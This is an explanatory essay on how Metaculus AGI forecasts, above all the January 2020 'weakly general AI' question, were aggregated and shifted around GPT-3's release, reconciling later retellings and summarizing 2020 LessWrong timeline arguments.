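# Metaculus AGI forecasts before and after GPT-3

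## What Metaculus asked and how it combined the answers

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where users estimate how likely future events are, or when they will happen. Its software combines their estimates into a single forecast. Users have submitted more than ten thousand questions since the site opened in 2015, according to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023). Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do the usual range of human intellectual work.

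People who look back at 2020 report very different dates for Metaculus's AGI forecast. Some put it in the early 2030s and others at about 2070. In a common account, forecasters expected AGI in the 2040s or later, then moved their dates closer after seeing GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020. The reported dates may differ partly because Metaculus had more than one AGI question, the conditions differed a good deal, and one of the questions later changed its name.

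### From single forecasts to a community median

Metaculus users answer a yes-or-no question by moving a slider to a probability. For a question about a date, they spread probability over the range of possible dates. According to Metaculus's help page, one slider sets the peak of a curve and two others set its shape. Users can combine up to five curves, each with its own weight, so someone who thinks AGI will come either very soon or much later can draw two peaks.

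The same forecast can also appear as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. The median is the date at which this curve reaches 50%. The dates at which it reaches 25% and 75% bound the interquartile range, a rough measure of the forecast's uncertainty. If a question has open bounds, users can put some probability before the first date on the scale or after the last.

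To combine the forecasts, Metaculus keeps only the latest one from each user and numbers them from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Forecast number *n* then gets a weight proportional to

$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

so newer forecasts count for more (recency weighting). Take a question with 100 forecasters. The newest forecast carries about 8,000 times the weight of the oldest, and the newest twelve hold about half of the total. The help page offers a rule of thumb: on a question with *N* forecasters, roughly √*N* of them have to enter or update a forecast to shift the result substantially.

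On a date question, the software adds the weighted curves into one community curve. The community median is the date at which this curve reaches 50%, and it can differ from the typical forecaster's median. Suppose three equally weighted users give AGI a 90%, a 50% and a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. The middle user's median is 2040, but the combined curve is at about 57% by then, so the community median is earlier.

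The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, as a Metaculus employee points out in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. A forecast from two years ago keeps its full weight if nobody has forecast since. Metaculus now withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime, but on a question open for 180 years that takes 18 years.

The formula probably applied in 2020, though the evidence is indirect. The help page gives no start date for it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (June 2021) described the community forecast as an average weighted by recency. Metaculus therefore likely used some form of recency weighting in the summer of 2020, but the paper doesn't confirm the exact weights. Recalculating a 2020 median with the formula above assumes that the weights were the same then.

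The community forecast can also move when nobody changes their mind, because the group of people forecasting changes (a composition effect). Metaculus illustrates this with a yes-or-no question. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, which gives a community forecast of 70%. Cedar joins at 20%, and the forecast drops to 60%. Bailey then withdraws, and it drops to 50%.

Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate, the "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to users with good track records. It is easy to confuse with the community forecast, but it probably plays little part in the disagreement about 2020. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* notes that the site usually hid this aggregate while a question was open. The AGI questions whose answers are dates were open throughout the period, so a figure copied from one of those pages in 2020 is most likely the community median.

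### The three questions

Forecasters answer the oldest of the three questions, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), with a probability. The user "Anthony", who opened it on 1 December 2016, is very likely Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who founded Metaculus with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin.

Forecasters answering this 2016 parity question assume that an exam will take place before 2040. Three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The exam lasts two hours, and the interviewers choose questions that should favor the humans. The machine and the students may use the internet but may not consult another person. A disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing whose they are. The question resolves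 as "yes" if the machine outscores at least two of the three students.

The exam sets a high bar and is easy to misread. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, presented it as basically a Turing test, which a machine passes if the interviewers can't tell it from a human scientist. The written conditions instead require the machine to get better marks, whether or not it seems human.

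A probability for one fixed year also doesn't give a median date without further assumptions. If the community gives parity a 60% chance before 2040, its median must be before 2040, but the probability doesn't determine which year. A rise from 55% to 65% would suggest that people expect parity sooner, but not how much sooner.

The second question does ask for a date. Anthony (2020) opened it on 18 January 2020, and it accepts dates up to 2200, as the page for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) shows. To resolve this January 2020 question, a single AI system has to meet four conditions:

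- It can reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot competition, and its silver award was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande dataset. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out what "it" is.
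- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The system has to work from images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image and standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

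The system must also be "unified", so four specialized programs behind one interface would not count. The system should be able, for instance, to explain how it solved an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing the game. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can resolve the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the decision comes later.

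All four tasks are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. Astral Codex Ten called the combination easier than full human-level intelligence, but said it would still take impressive generality. Much of the difficulty lies in the side conditions. A system could excel at mathematics and still fail because its training data included too many SAT exams, or because nobody had trained it on an old video game. Forecasters who read only the title could reasonably give very different dates from those who read the conditions, and the community median combines both groups' answers.

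The background text on the question page may also have influenced the forecasts. A later copy, circulated as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), cites two surveys of experts. In one, half of the AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth put the 50% mark at 2100 or later. In the other, the middle half of the combined probability ran from 2040 to well past 2100. If the same text was there from the start, the first forecasters would have read these dates just before entering their own forecasts.

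Matthew Barnett wrote the third question, which opened on 23 August 2020. It asks when the first "general AI system" will arrive, and its conditions are much harder. They appear in full in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy on a prediction-market site:

- The system passes a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which the judges try to unmask it with difficult questions and the participants can exchange text, images and audio files.
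- Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or does something equivalent.
- It answers questions from many fields of expertise, with at least 75% accuracy in every subject of a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, another benchmark from Hendrycks and colleagues, and only its first answer to each problem counts.

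The August 2020 question keeps the rule about a unified system, but it drops the typical college graduate as the standard and requires only that "at least some humans" can complete each task. It also adds a condition on robotics, which the January 2020 question leaves out. Any system that met the August conditions would probably meet the January ones first or soon after, so the August question should have a later median even if the same people answered both on the same day. Comparing a January 2020 figure from the older question with a later figure from the August question would therefore hide a move toward earlier dates, or make it look like a move toward later ones.

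Somebody must have edited the August conditions after the question opened. Hendrycks and colleagues published the question-answering dataset in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021, so neither could have been in the public text on 23 August 2020. The copy also specifies a "circa-2021" model car. The earliest forecasters therefore answered a somewhat different version, and the current text is a poor guide to what they read.

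### How "AGI" became "weakly general AI"

The January 2020 question originally defined "an artificial general intelligence" as a system that met the four conditions. The current text defines only an "AI system", and the title asks about the first "weakly general" one. The four tests and the unity rule are worded the same in both versions, so medians from before and after the renaming are comparable, at least as far as the criteria go.

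The title changed some time between February 2021 and January 2023. On 8 February 2021, Astral Codex Ten still described the question as one about the "first AGI". Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2023), posted in January, repeats the new title. The copy under Our World in Data's name shows the new title next to 18 January 2020, but that is the day the question opened, so it isn't evidence of an earlier change.

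The renaming makes old references hard to follow. In the spring of 2020, "the Metaculus AGI question" could have meant the one with the SAT and the video game, but today it may well mean Barnett's. A reader who follows a link from an old blog post now lands on a page about "weakly general AI" and might think the blogger picked the wrong question.

### Where GPT-3 falls in the sequence

Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published on 28 May 2020. GPT-3 generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about ten times as many as any comparable earlier language model. The paper concentrated on what it called few-shot learning, in which a user writes a few examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and then adds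 a new English word. The model continues the pattern, often correctly, without further training. On 11 June OpenAI began giving selected outside users access to the model, and over the following weeks many people saw its output for the first time.

When the GPT-3 paper came out, the 2016 parity question had been open for three and a half years and the January 2020 question for 131 days. Barnett's question opened about twelve weeks later, so it can only show how expectations developed after GPT-3 was public. The parity question has years of earlier forecasts, but they are probabilities, not dates. Only the January 2020 question can provide a median date from before GPT-3. In practice, its record from that period is slightly shorter than 131 days, because Metaculus hides the community forecast for a while after a question opens so that the first few entries don't sway everyone else.

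## The recorded medians and the later accounts of them

Nobody appears to have recorded the January 2020 question's median before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, though an undiscovered forum post or Metaculus comment may include it. Metaculus plots each forecast's history on an interactive chart, but copies of the page usually keep only the text. For example, a copy of Anthony's question page from late 2025 contains that day's estimate but no earlier ones.

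Five readings of the question's median survive from 2020 and 2021. Astral Codex Ten published one at the time, about eight months after the GPT-3 paper. The other four come from retrospective accounts from 2022 or 2023.

### Five readings of the January 2020 question

On 8 February 2021, Astral Codex Ten reported a median of 2036 and an interquartile range of 2029 to 2059, which extends 7 years below the median and 23 years above it. The community gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within a few years and a 10% chance of taking more than a century. Because the forecast was skewed toward later dates, its mean would be much later than its median.

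Three more readings come from the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April 2022 that the median had moved to 2036, six years earlier than before. Greg Colbourn replied that it had reached a low of 2032 in August 2020, then climbed as high as 2047 by October 2021. Another commenter, AllAmericanBreakfast, gave 2032 for November 2020. Both commenters were presumably reading Metaculus's chart, and neither gave a range. Their figures for 2020 also fit a forum remark from September 2020, which placed Metaculus's forecast roughly between 2027 and 2038.

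*Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, gives the earliest reading, a median of 2050 in early 2020. The line in the article's screenshot of the Metaculus chart also starts at about 2050, so the reading comes from the question's first weeks, not from just before GPT-3.

Only about 20 people had forecast at the start, according to The Decoder. If Metaculus was already using its current weighting formula, the newest five had just over half of the total weight. A few new forecasters could have moved the median by years.

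The table lists these readings and the one surviving description of the August 2020 question in this period. The description comes from a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, that followed *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023).

| Question | Date of reading | Community median | Interquartile range | Source | When recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
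| January 2020 | Early 2020 | 2050 | Not given | The Decoder | Looking back, 2023 |
| January 2020 | August 2020 | 2032 (low point) | Not given | Greg Colbourn, replying to Leong | Looking back, April 2022 |
| January 2020 | November 2020 | 2032 | Not given | AllAmericanBreakfast, replying to Leong | Looking back, April 2022 |
| January 2020 | 8 February 2021 | 2036 | 2029–2059 | Astral Codex Ten | At the time |
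| January 2020 | By October 2021 | 2047 (peak) | Not given | Greg Colbourn, replying to Leong | Looking back, April 2022 |
| August 2020 | All of 2021 | Rising, no figure | Not given | Gwern, replying to Leong | Looking back, March 2023 |

Taken at face value, the readings show the median falling 18 years between the first weeks of 2020 and August, then rising 15 years by October 2021. The fall is as large as the common account suggests, but we can't tell when it happened because there are no readings between those first weeks and August. The median could have dropped in February, when a handful of new forecasters could have moved it, or in July, when people were trying GPT-3, or it could have fallen in several steps.

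Colbourn's comment limits how early the median could have been in the missing months. If 2032 was the low point on the chart, the median before GPT-3 was no earlier than that. Given the starting value, the natural guess is that it was between 2032 and about 2050, though it could have temporarily risen above 2050.

### Why the EA Forum figures belong to this question

Leong's post and the replies refer to "AGI", which by April 2022 could have meant either of Metaculus's date questions. Three pieces of evidence suggest they meant the January 2020 question.

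Eight days after Leong's post, a commenter listed the two medians separately in reply to a request for numbers in Gaensbauer (2022), *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*. The median was 2045 for the August 2020 question, with an interquartile range of 2032 to 2067, and 2032 for the January 2020 question. Leong's figure of 2036 fits the January 2020 median, which was falling from 2042 to 2032. If 2036 were the August 2020 median, that median would have had to move nine years later in eight days, while the forecast for the easier question was very low.

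Ryan Carey, replying to Leong, warned that the criteria amounted to one system solving four tasks that were "already almost solved". Both questions have four conditions, but his description fits the one with the SAT and the video game much better. The other requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, which few people in 2022 would have called almost solved.

A low point in August 2020 is also very unlikely to have come from the question that opened that month. That question was open for only the last nine days of August, and Metaculus initially hides the community forecast on a new question.

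### What remains of the other two questions

No probability for the 2016 parity question seems to survive from either side of GPT-3's release. A late-2025 copy of Anthony's parity question gives only that day's forecast. Astral Codex Ten discussed the parity forecast in February 2021 without giving the percentage, but called it "a much bolder prediction" than the 2036 median, which suggests that the community thought parity before 2040 fairly likely.

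The Astral Codex Ten post includes a number that readers could mistake for the parity forecast. Another Metaculus question asked whether the odds on parity would triple within a month, and the post used a rise from 60% to 81.8% only to illustrate what tripling means. The parity question has the longest history before GPT-3, but it can't be used for a before-and-after comparison unless someone recovers the data behind its chart.

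There is no recorded figure for the August 2020 question, but a user called Gabe M plotted its median over time in the replies to Leong's 2023 post. The writer Gwern saw an inverted V in the plot, with the median drifting later through all of 2021 and then dropping steeply. Another commenter, dsj, thought the data were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month, but also described a slow upward trend before it.

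Gabe M fitted a straight line to the plot. The line falls by 5.5 years for each calendar year, and it meets the current date at 2025.77, or October 2025. That is enough to reconstruct it. At time *t*, the fitted median is

$$m(t) = 2025.77 + 5.5 \times (2025.77 - t)$$

This fit gives about 2054 for late August 2020, when the question opened. Gabe M's first version, with slightly different data, gives about 2057. Both are estimates rather than recorded medians, and a straight line can miss any particular point by years. When data rise and then fall, a straight line tends to run too high at both ends. If Gwern described the shape correctly, the median in the question's first months was probably earlier than 2054.

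A median of 2054 or somewhat earlier is plausible given the median of 2032 for the easier question. In the autumn of 2020, someone could have correctly reported that Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in about 12 years or in about 30, depending on which question they cited.

### Three starting points: 2050, 2070 and 2100

Later writers disagree widely about where the forecasts began. The Decoder says they started at 2050. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours says they put AGI 50 years away in 2020, and the investment firm ARK Invest says they put it 80 years away before GPT-3. Only The Decoder's figure fits the surviving readings without further explanation.

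The Decoder's article is slightly inconsistent about the forecast from early 2020. It first puts the forecast of January 2026 about 25 years earlier than that one, which implies 2051, but later gives 2050, a difference explained by rounding. The timing is more confusing, because after describing how the August 2020 question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, the article adds that the community had "again" moved the date by about 25 years "within a year".

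That is right for the August 2020 question. On the January 2020 question, the forecast took more than three years to move 25 years earlier, and by The Decoder's numbers about 17 of those years came in the last year, when it moved from October 2042 to January 2026. Lifeboat Foundation's copy, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), is dated 18 July 2023, so the article is no later than that. Someone who took "again" literally would think the forecast of about 2051 was made in 2022, two years after GPT-3, and conclude that GPT-3 had made no difference.

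The dates in the body of the article are more believable. Its figure of October 2042 matches the level from which, according to Leong, the median dropped in April 2022. This gives some reason to trust The Decoder's reading of the same chart for early 2020. Its earlier figure of 2050 is also compatible with the EA Forum's 2032, since the two are for the same question several months apart. Because the article gives only 2050 and 2042, a reader would picture a slow decline, but the median had dropped to 2032 and then come most of the way back.

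80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* refers to "a median of 50 years away as recently as 2020", which would be about 2070. The graph's caption calls it the mean and gives a fall from 50 years to five in four years. The article describes a definition with four conditions, one of which involves robotics, so it must be about the August 2020 question. The 50-year figure could then come only from the last four months of 2020, after GPT-3, and doesn't contradict what The Decoder reported about the other question.

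A median of 2070 does seem too late for the August 2020 question. A least-squares line passes through the average of its data, so if the readings in Gabe M's plot were evenly spaced from August 2020 to March 2023, they averaged about 2047. Suppose the median started at 2070 and stayed there or drifted upward until the end of 2021. The remaining readings would then have had to average about 2021 or earlier, which was already in the past when people made those forecasts. The median could still have spiked briefly to 2070 in late 2020, but it could not have stayed there through 2021.

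A mean of 2070 is quite possible, because a forecast's mean can be much later than its median. If the probability in the forecast that Astral Codex Ten described in February 2021 is spread evenly within each band, with the last 10% between 2121 and 2200, the mean is about 2056, some 20 years after the median. With a similar gap, a median around 2050 on the August 2020 question would correspond to a mean around 2070.

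But the explanation works only for the start of the graph. 80,000 Hours gives a median of 2031 as of December 2024, six or seven years away. The mean of a forecast with a long tail should be later than its median, yet the caption gives a mean of five years. Perhaps "mean" loosely refers to the community forecast, which Metaculus produces by averaging people's curves. If so, the 50-year figure is a median and conflicts with the plot. The wording is ambiguous, so it is safest not to use that figure as a median for 2020.

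The figure from ARK Invest, an American investment manager whose funds buy shares in technology companies, is the most dramatic and the least useful as a record. *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) includes ARK's chart "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated", which gives the expected wait for general AI as 80, 50, 34, 18 and finally 8 years. GPT-3, Google's conversational system LaMDA 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 apparently mark the steps between these values. ARK labels the 80-year value the "pre GPT-3 average"; counted from 2020, it would put general AI in 2100.

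The benchmark that ARK Invest describes includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and the assembly of a model car. These are conditions of the August 2020 question, so Metaculus can't have had an average for that benchmark before GPT-3. ARK partly explains this in small print below the chart, where it calls the green lines "derived estimates" for the harder benchmark, based on forecasts for a weaker one. The weaker one is most likely the January 2020 question. The 80 years would then be ARK's own calculation, not a forecast by Metaculus users.

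ARK doesn't give the formula, but it may have multiplied the January 2020 medians by a constant, which would shift the whole curve upward on the chart's logarithmic scale. The Decoder's 2050 was 30 years away in early 2020, and multiplying that by about 2.7 gives ARK's first value, 80 years. This multiplier lies between two later ratios of the wait on the harder question to the wait on the easier one. The ratio was 2.3 on the medians that the commenter gave Gaensbauer in April 2022, and about 3.3 by July 2023 on The Decoder's figures. The same multiplier would reduce ARK's next value, 50 years, to about 19 years on the easier question, which is within the range of roughly 12 to 25 years implied by the readings from August 2020 to October 2021. The constant multiplier is a guess, but it would reconcile ARK's first two values with the surviving record.

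Using the mean instead of the median would not be enough to reach 2100. If the median was 2050, half of the probability was before that year. If that half averaged 2037, the other half would have had to average 2163, on a scale that ended in 2200, for the overall mean to be 2100. Forecasters would have had to believe that AGI would come either within 30 years or, failing that, most likely well into the next century, with little chance in the decades between.

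ARK also has a reason to prefer a high starting value. The chart continues to 2030 with two scenarios: the current forecast is "well-tuned", or "forecaster error continues". The larger the past error looks, the sooner general AI arrives in the second scenario, and a firm that sells technology funds benefits if investors believe it. That doesn't make the chart wrong, and its last value of 8 years roughly agrees with the October 2031 median in The Decoder. But a multiplier also enlarges any change. If the January 2020 median fell from 30 years away to 12, multiplying by the same 2.7 would turn this into a fall from 80 years to 32, a drop of 48 years instead of 18.

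## What forecasters argued about GPT-3 in 2020

The surviving medians don't include forecasters' reasons, so we have to rely on what people wrote in mid-2020, mostly on LessWrong. Some of these writers also used Metaculus or borrowed its definitions, but they are not a representative sample of its users. They chose to write, they read one another's posts, and they probably cared more about AI than the average forecaster did. Their posts show which arguments were circulating, but not how many forecasters accepted them.

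### The scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay that Gwern kept revising for months, makes the fullest case that GPT-3 brought AGI closer. OpenAI had kept GPT-3's design close to that of its predecessor, GPT-2, but made the model 117 times larger. Gwern had expected the gains from size to shrink by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters, because several other large models had seemed like evidence for this. Instead, GPT-3's prediction error fell about as far as OpenAI's measurements on smaller models had implied.

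Larger models also gained abilities nobody had designed, above all few-shot learning. Gwern argues that this happens because, with enough varied data, learning the rules behind text is the most efficient way to predict it. For example, a small model can memorize sums, but the internet contains too many to store, and past some point a general rule for addition takes up less space than the list.

The argument for general intelligence extends this idea to everything people write about. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning which letters are common cuts that to about 5 bits, and learning words and simple grammar cuts it to about 2. Gwern estimates that people need about 0.7. The remaining errors are rare and hard to eliminate, such as writing that ice cream in a freezer will "melt", or forgetting that a character has died. A model that stopped making them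 would have to know roughly what people know. Gwern uses the term "strong scaling hypothesis" for the view that simple networks will reach general intelligence through size alone. Gwern attributes a weaker version to the AI company DeepMind, in which size matters but researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one.

Gwern had long found this argument logically sound but unconvincing, "too much like a magic trick". Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or impossibly large models. GPT-3 mattered because it cost about $5 million to train and had run into neither obstacle. That is evidence that the scaling curve continued, but not that it leads to general intelligence. Gwern knew of nobody who could say which abilities the next reduction in error would bring.

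Gwern guessed, judging the graphs by eye, that a model with 10 trillion parameters would master Winogrande, the pronoun test in the January 2020 question. Anyone who agreed had a reason to forecast an earlier date for that question, whatever they thought about AGI in general.

The scaling laws have mostly held since then, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of a well-known 2020 AI forecast. Gwern was less accurate about what companies would do. Gwern called an arms race unlikely in the essay, and noted on 26 October 2020 that nobody else had trained a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters. An editor's note from October 2025 has the answer "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question of whether GPT-3 would start a race to train models 100 times larger on text, video and thousands of tasks.

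Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled that most people who noticed the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 scoffed at it, and that the consensus was disappointment. Public interest grew only once people could try the model, so if GPT-3 moved the Metaculus median, it more likely did so in July than in May.

### From a loss curve to a date

In September 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo asked on LessWrong where human performance would fall on the GPT-3 paper's graphs. In a reply in the discussion, *Where is human level on text prediction*, Gwern used the graphs to estimate when a model would reach human-level prediction, and got 2027 and 2038. Other participants credit Gwern with the reply, and a footnote in the scaling essay repeats the calculation almost word for word. The September 2020 remark about Metaculus's forecast comes from the reply's last line.

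The calculation starts from a curve in the GPT-3 paper:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and *C* is the computation used in training. The unit of *C* is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. Gwern assumed that people would score about half that, 0.86, and solved for *C*. The exponent is so small that halving the loss takes 2.2 million times more computation. (An exact halving takes 1.9 million times more; the difference comes from rounding the target to 0.86.)

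Gwern then dated this with two trends:

- The computation in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. Gwern counted 22 doublings, or 6.3 years, which leads to 2027. The base-2 logarithm of 2.2 million is actually about 21, so the trend would have reached the target in about six years, in the second half of 2026. Gwern thought the trend was unlikely to last that long.
- The cost of a fixed level of performance had been halving every 16 months. A model needing 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, and the price would fall to $1 billion in about 2038.

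The human score is the weak step because nobody had measured how well people predict the kind of text that the curve describes. Gwern inferred the factor of two from other datasets, where researchers report perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a predictor is choosing between. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so doubling the perplexity does not double the loss. If GPT-3 had twice the human perplexity, the human loss would be about 1.04, and reaching it would take only about 40,000 times more computation. The same two trends would then give dates of about 2025 and 2030.

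The essay's claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss has a similar problem. The essay gives GPT-2's loss in bits, but GPT-3's figure appears to use natural logarithms. In the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter. This correction helps Gwern's argument, because on the curve another thousandfold increase in computation would reduce the loss by 28%, about as much as the step that produced GPT-3's new abilities.

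In another answer, a respondent claimed that GPT-3 already predicted text better than people. The respondent converted its loss of 1.73 to 0.62 bits per character, slightly below a published range of 0.65 to 1.10 for the lowest loss people could achieve. Kokotajlo said this would lengthen his timelines a bit, because he had worried that predicting text as well as a person might require general intelligence, which GPT-3 clearly lacked.

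Later experiments support this second answer. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* found that people did worse than relatively small language models, both at predicting the next token and on perplexity. The human score was therefore a poor marker for AGI, and neither of Gwern's dates is much help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

The faster growth trend proved more accurate. Astral Codex Ten reports that training computation grew by a factor of about 3.6 each year, while better algorithms made each unit of computation about three times as effective each year. Together, these multiplied effective computation by 10.7 a year, enough for a 2.2-million-fold increase in a little over six years. The 16-month halving was too slow. Researchers had measured it on an old image-recognition task, and it covered only improvements in algorithms, not cheaper chips.

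### Fourteen forecasts on LessWrong

A month before Gwern's calculation, LessWrong had hosted a thread where fourteen users posted AGI forecasts as probability curves. The organizers' summary, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, combined the curves, giving more weight to comments with more votes. The combined forecast had a median of 20 June 2047. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100.

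The organizers didn't define AGI, and they shared the combined figures mostly out of curiosity. The 2047 median is about 15 years later than Metaculus's median that month for the January 2020 question. But some participants were forecasting a much larger change than an AI passing the four tests in that question, so the gap shouldn't be read as a disagreement about GPT-3.

The most likely single date in the combined forecast was November 2033, well before the median. Many participants had considered two cases. They expected AGI within about 15 years if current methods were enough, but thought it could come at almost any time this century if it needed new ideas.

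Ethan Perez set out this structure most clearly, using a Metaculus definition of AGI as a single model that can see, talk, act and reason. He divided the route through existing methods into three stages:

1. A language model reaches human-level language ability, with a probability of 3/4, in about 2.5 years.
2. Developers add vision, with a probability of 2/3, in about four more years.
3. The model learns to act, for example by navigating web pages, with a probability of 1/2, in about two more years.

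Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 25% chance of AGI from existing methods, with a median of 2029. Perez assigned another 60% to AGI that depended on a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict, spread that share evenly over the years to 2100, and put the remaining 15% after 2100.

A moderate change in someone's confidence that scaling existing methods will work can move the median of this kind of forecast by decades. Perez's figures give a median of about 2053 when calculated exactly, though the curve he posted had a median of 2046 because the drawing tool smoothed it. If GPT-3 had raised someone's confidence in existing methods from 10% to 40%, and everything else had stayed in proportion, their median would have moved from about 2064 to about 2037.

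Developers have since taken roughly the route that Perez described, adding images to language models and then training them to carry out tasks. He was right about the order, but his estimate for language was optimistic if it referred to reliable reasoning.

Kokotajlo was more confident, with a median of late 2034 and a 39% chance of AGI before 2030. He argued that if AGI needed no more than 100,000 times the computation then in use, developers would probably get there within about five years, because much of the hardware already existed. If it needed far more, new ideas would have to come first. He therefore expected either an early success or a long wait, and if AGI hadn't arrived by 2040, he gave it only about a 30% chance of ever arriving. A year later his median had moved to 2030, although he had become more aware of how much engineering and chip manufacturing further scaling would take.

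At the growth rate that Astral Codex Ten reports, effective computation increased 100,000-fold in just under five years. Kokotajlo was about right on the pace, but the same review still places AGI in the future as of 2026. His later forecasts have also been somewhat too fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress that he co-wrote.

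### Reasons to expect a longer wait

A user called SDM wrote the main reply to Kokotajlo and gave AGI before 2030 only a 5% chance. GPT-3 impressed SDM, who thought a larger version might soon respond to text almost as well as a person. But language was only one item on a list of missing abilities that SDM took from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A system would also have to build up knowledge over time, discover new kinds of action and manage its own thinking during long plans. SDM saw no reason why better text prediction would bring the last two of these abilities.

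SDM made a rough estimate of when AGI would arrive from the history of AI research. Researchers had taken about six decades to get through search, image recognition and most of language, so even at twice the speed, the remaining steps would take about three more decades, until around 2050. Kokotajlo objected that other trends pointed to much earlier dates. If models and computation kept growing as they had, a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would arrive in about three years and match people at almost every text task. SDM replied that such a model could transform the economy and still not be AGI, because it would remain a text generator without goals or plans.

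SDM was partly right. Planning did take something besides larger text predictors. Astral Codex Ten points out that the length of tasks AI systems can complete rose more steeply from about 2024, when developers began letting models do more computation while answering. But planning took years rather than decades, and in 2026 the same review put the length of tasks AI could handle at close to a day of human work. SDM had also said that human-like language by 2025 would be a reason to expect the other steps sooner.

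Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models and the hardware that runs them, argued that physics limits how much computers can improve. Chips can't have parts smaller than atoms, they can shed only so much heat, and signals between them can't travel faster than light. Adding processors helps less and less as they spend more time communicating. Dettmers expected chips to improve capability by about another factor of 100, with perhaps 10 to 100 times more from better network designs, and thought that this would fall far short of a brain. He thought that only quantum computers might close the gap, in about 2035 to 2037, and that otherwise AGI would never arrive.

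Another participant answered the point about light by imagining a computer the size of the Moon. It could still keep up with a brain, they argued, because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light covers 1,500 kilometers in that time.

Dettmers also used an unusually strict definition of AGI, under which it makes no "silly" mistakes. He said he would roughly agree with Perez under a looser one, so much of their apparent disagreement came from the definition. At the rate given above, training computation grew about 600-fold from 2020 to 2025. Companies achieved this partly by spending more and training for longer, so the growth doesn't contradict the limits he described for individual chips, but those limits didn't stop it as early as he expected.

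A third objection came from a participant who thought that "lots of people have updated too much on GPT-3" and that current methods still lacked key insights, though research was moving fast enough to find them before long. The remark is evidence that people were changing their minds. Another forecaster, who expected models with quadrillions of parameters by the end of the decade, admitted that the idea would have seemed laughable five months earlier. No new paradigm on the scale of deep learning has since replaced it, so the missing insights have so far turned out to be smaller than the first participant suggested.

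The user datscilly relied on history instead of GPT-3. AI research was 64 years old in 2020, counting from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. If a search has lasted 64 years and we know nothing else about it, a simple rule puts the chance of success within another *t* years at

$$P(t) = \frac{t}{t + 64}$$

This gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2084. But datscilly also considered the case in which existing methods scale to AGI, and gave a middle range of 2028 to 2045 for it. Datscilly noted that this range was closer to the Metaculus forecast, which suggests that many Metaculus users already expected existing methods to lead to AGI.

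Among the forecasts explained in detail, the latest median was January 2079, and it was probably Matthew Barnett's. In a later note under the forecast, the forecaster mentioned having found a satisfactory definition of AGI, which fits the rewriting of Barnett's August 2020 question. The forecast was for the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress, a higher bar than any of the Metaculus tests. The forecaster expected it to take a long time to turn expensive demonstrations into useful products, and expected a few tasks that are hard to automate to hold back the rest of the economy.

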